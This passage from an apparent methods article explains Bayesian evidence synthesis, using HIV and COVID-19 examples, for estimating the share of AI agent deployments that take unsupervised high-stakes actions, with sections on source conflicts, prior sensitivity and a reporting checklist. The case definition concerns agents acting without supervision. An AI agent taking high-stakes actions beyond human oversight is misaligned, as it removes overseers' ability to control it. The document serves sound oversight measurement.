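These equations assume that software deployments missing from telemetry resemble the covered ones and that the total of 100,000 is known. A list-overlap estimate could supply that total and its uncertainty.

The analyst combines the sources using Bayes' rule:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood of source 1 × likelihood of source 2 × …

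The prior describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. Each likelihood measures how well each value predicts the data from one source. If the panel finds y cases among n independent deployments, its likelihood is proportional to c^y × (1 − c)^(n − y). Multiplying the likelihoods requires independent sources, so an organisation that appears in both the panel and the survey shouldn't count twice.

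Once r determines k, six unknowns remain: r, a, b, c, Se and Sp. The other seven sources provide seven measurements, so one is left over as a check. Suppose the panel attracts careful volunteers and reports 7% instead of 10.4%. Combined with telemetry, the panel result implies that 0.1 × 6% + 0.9 × 7% = 6.9% of all non-software deployments are cases, while the random survey gives 10%. Averaging the two estimates would hide this gap, which would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the panel and the survey each had as much information as 1,000 independent deployments.

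After finding such a conflict, the analyst can add a bias parameter to the model, for example by letting the panel's odds differ from the true odds by an unknown factor. In *Bayesian evidence synthesis to estimate HIV prevalence*, Rosinska, Gwiazda and colleagues (2015) added bias parameters for possibly unrepresentative sources and reran their analysis of HIV among men who have sex with men in Poland.

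Analysts may also be able to use only the part of a source that seems reliable. Presanis and colleagues (2021) had data from a survey at gay venues in London that probably overstated HIV prevalence, so they used it only to compare undiagnosed infection between men who had attended sexual health clinics and men who had not. Similarly, a panel of careful companies might overstate how well companies supervise agents but still give a fair comparison between banks and law firms.

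### How priors can hide ignorance

Without the panel and the random survey, nothing in the data measures c. A Bayesian model can still produce an estimate, but it depends on the prior. If the analyst treats all odds ratios from 1 to 2.5 as equally likely and knows everything else exactly, the median estimate is 4.3%, with a 95% interval of 3.3% to 5.2%. The median is close to the true 4.4% only because the analyst happened to choose a good prior. An analyst who allowed odds ratios of only 1 to 1.3 would report at most 3.6%.

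Collecting more telemetry of the same kind wouldn't settle the disagreement. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) explains that when data only limit a quantity to a range, an informative prior still affects the result within that range, however much data there is. An analyst can remove the uncertainty by fixing the unknown at a single value, but *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) calls the certainty this produces in standard parametric models "completely artificial".

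The London HIV estimate shows how much this can matter. Jackson and colleagues estimated 804 undiagnosed infections, with a standard deviation of 323, when they made strong assumptions about men whom clinics hadn't tested and included the clinic data that depended on those assumptions. When they left out both, the estimate was 5,164, with a standard deviation of 3,271. One assumption was that the odds of infection among men whom clinics had not offered a test were between half and one and a half times the odds among tested men. That may well be reasonable, but readers need to know that the small margin of error depends on it.

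Weak priors can also distort an estimate. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) investigated an estimate of how many people in Melbourne had COVID-19 antibodies, based on 4,799 blood donors, of whom 77 tested positive. The model corrected for test errors and unrepresentative donors together, and its estimate fell as the analysts added background characteristics. The same decline appeared when they estimated prevalence among the donors themselves, so adjusting to the city's population couldn't explain it.

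Kuh and colleagues traced the problem to weak priors on the effects of those characteristics. As they added characteristics to the model, these priors changed its estimate of the test's specificity, which lowered the estimated prevalence. Analysts of agent data could check for this by adding characteristics one at a time and seeing whether the model still reproduces the flagged share in the log.

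The best protection against relying too much on one prior is to publish the estimate under several, along with the range that the data and stated limits allow without any prior. If the estimate changes a lot from one prior to another, the data contain little information about the missing deployments.

### A checklist for reporting the estimate

Global health researchers have a checklist called GATHER, which lists 18 items that a published estimate should report. According to *Global estimates of country health indicators*, these include the population and period, the data inputs, the rules for excluding data, and how to obtain the computer code. *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* cautions that following the checklist doesn't show that an estimate is good. The analyst who stopped at an odds ratio of 1.5 could report every item correctly and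 still be wrong, but readers could see which assumption to question.

A shorter list would cover the essentials for agents. These are the entries for the first year of the invented population:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | All agent deployments in the country in one month, including those missing from telemetry |
| Unit | Deployment |
| Case definition | At least one unsupervised high-stakes action during the month, at the "probable" tier |
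| Coverage | 50% of software deployments and 10% of others |
| Error rates | Sensitivity 90%; specificity 99%, with an audit range of 98.8% to 99.2% |
| Assumptions | Missing software deployments resemble covered ones; missing deployments elsewhere have 1 to 2.5 times the odds of being cases |
| Range | 3.2% to 5.3% if error rates and sector sizes are exact; 2.9% to 5.9% if specificity and sector sizes are uncertain |
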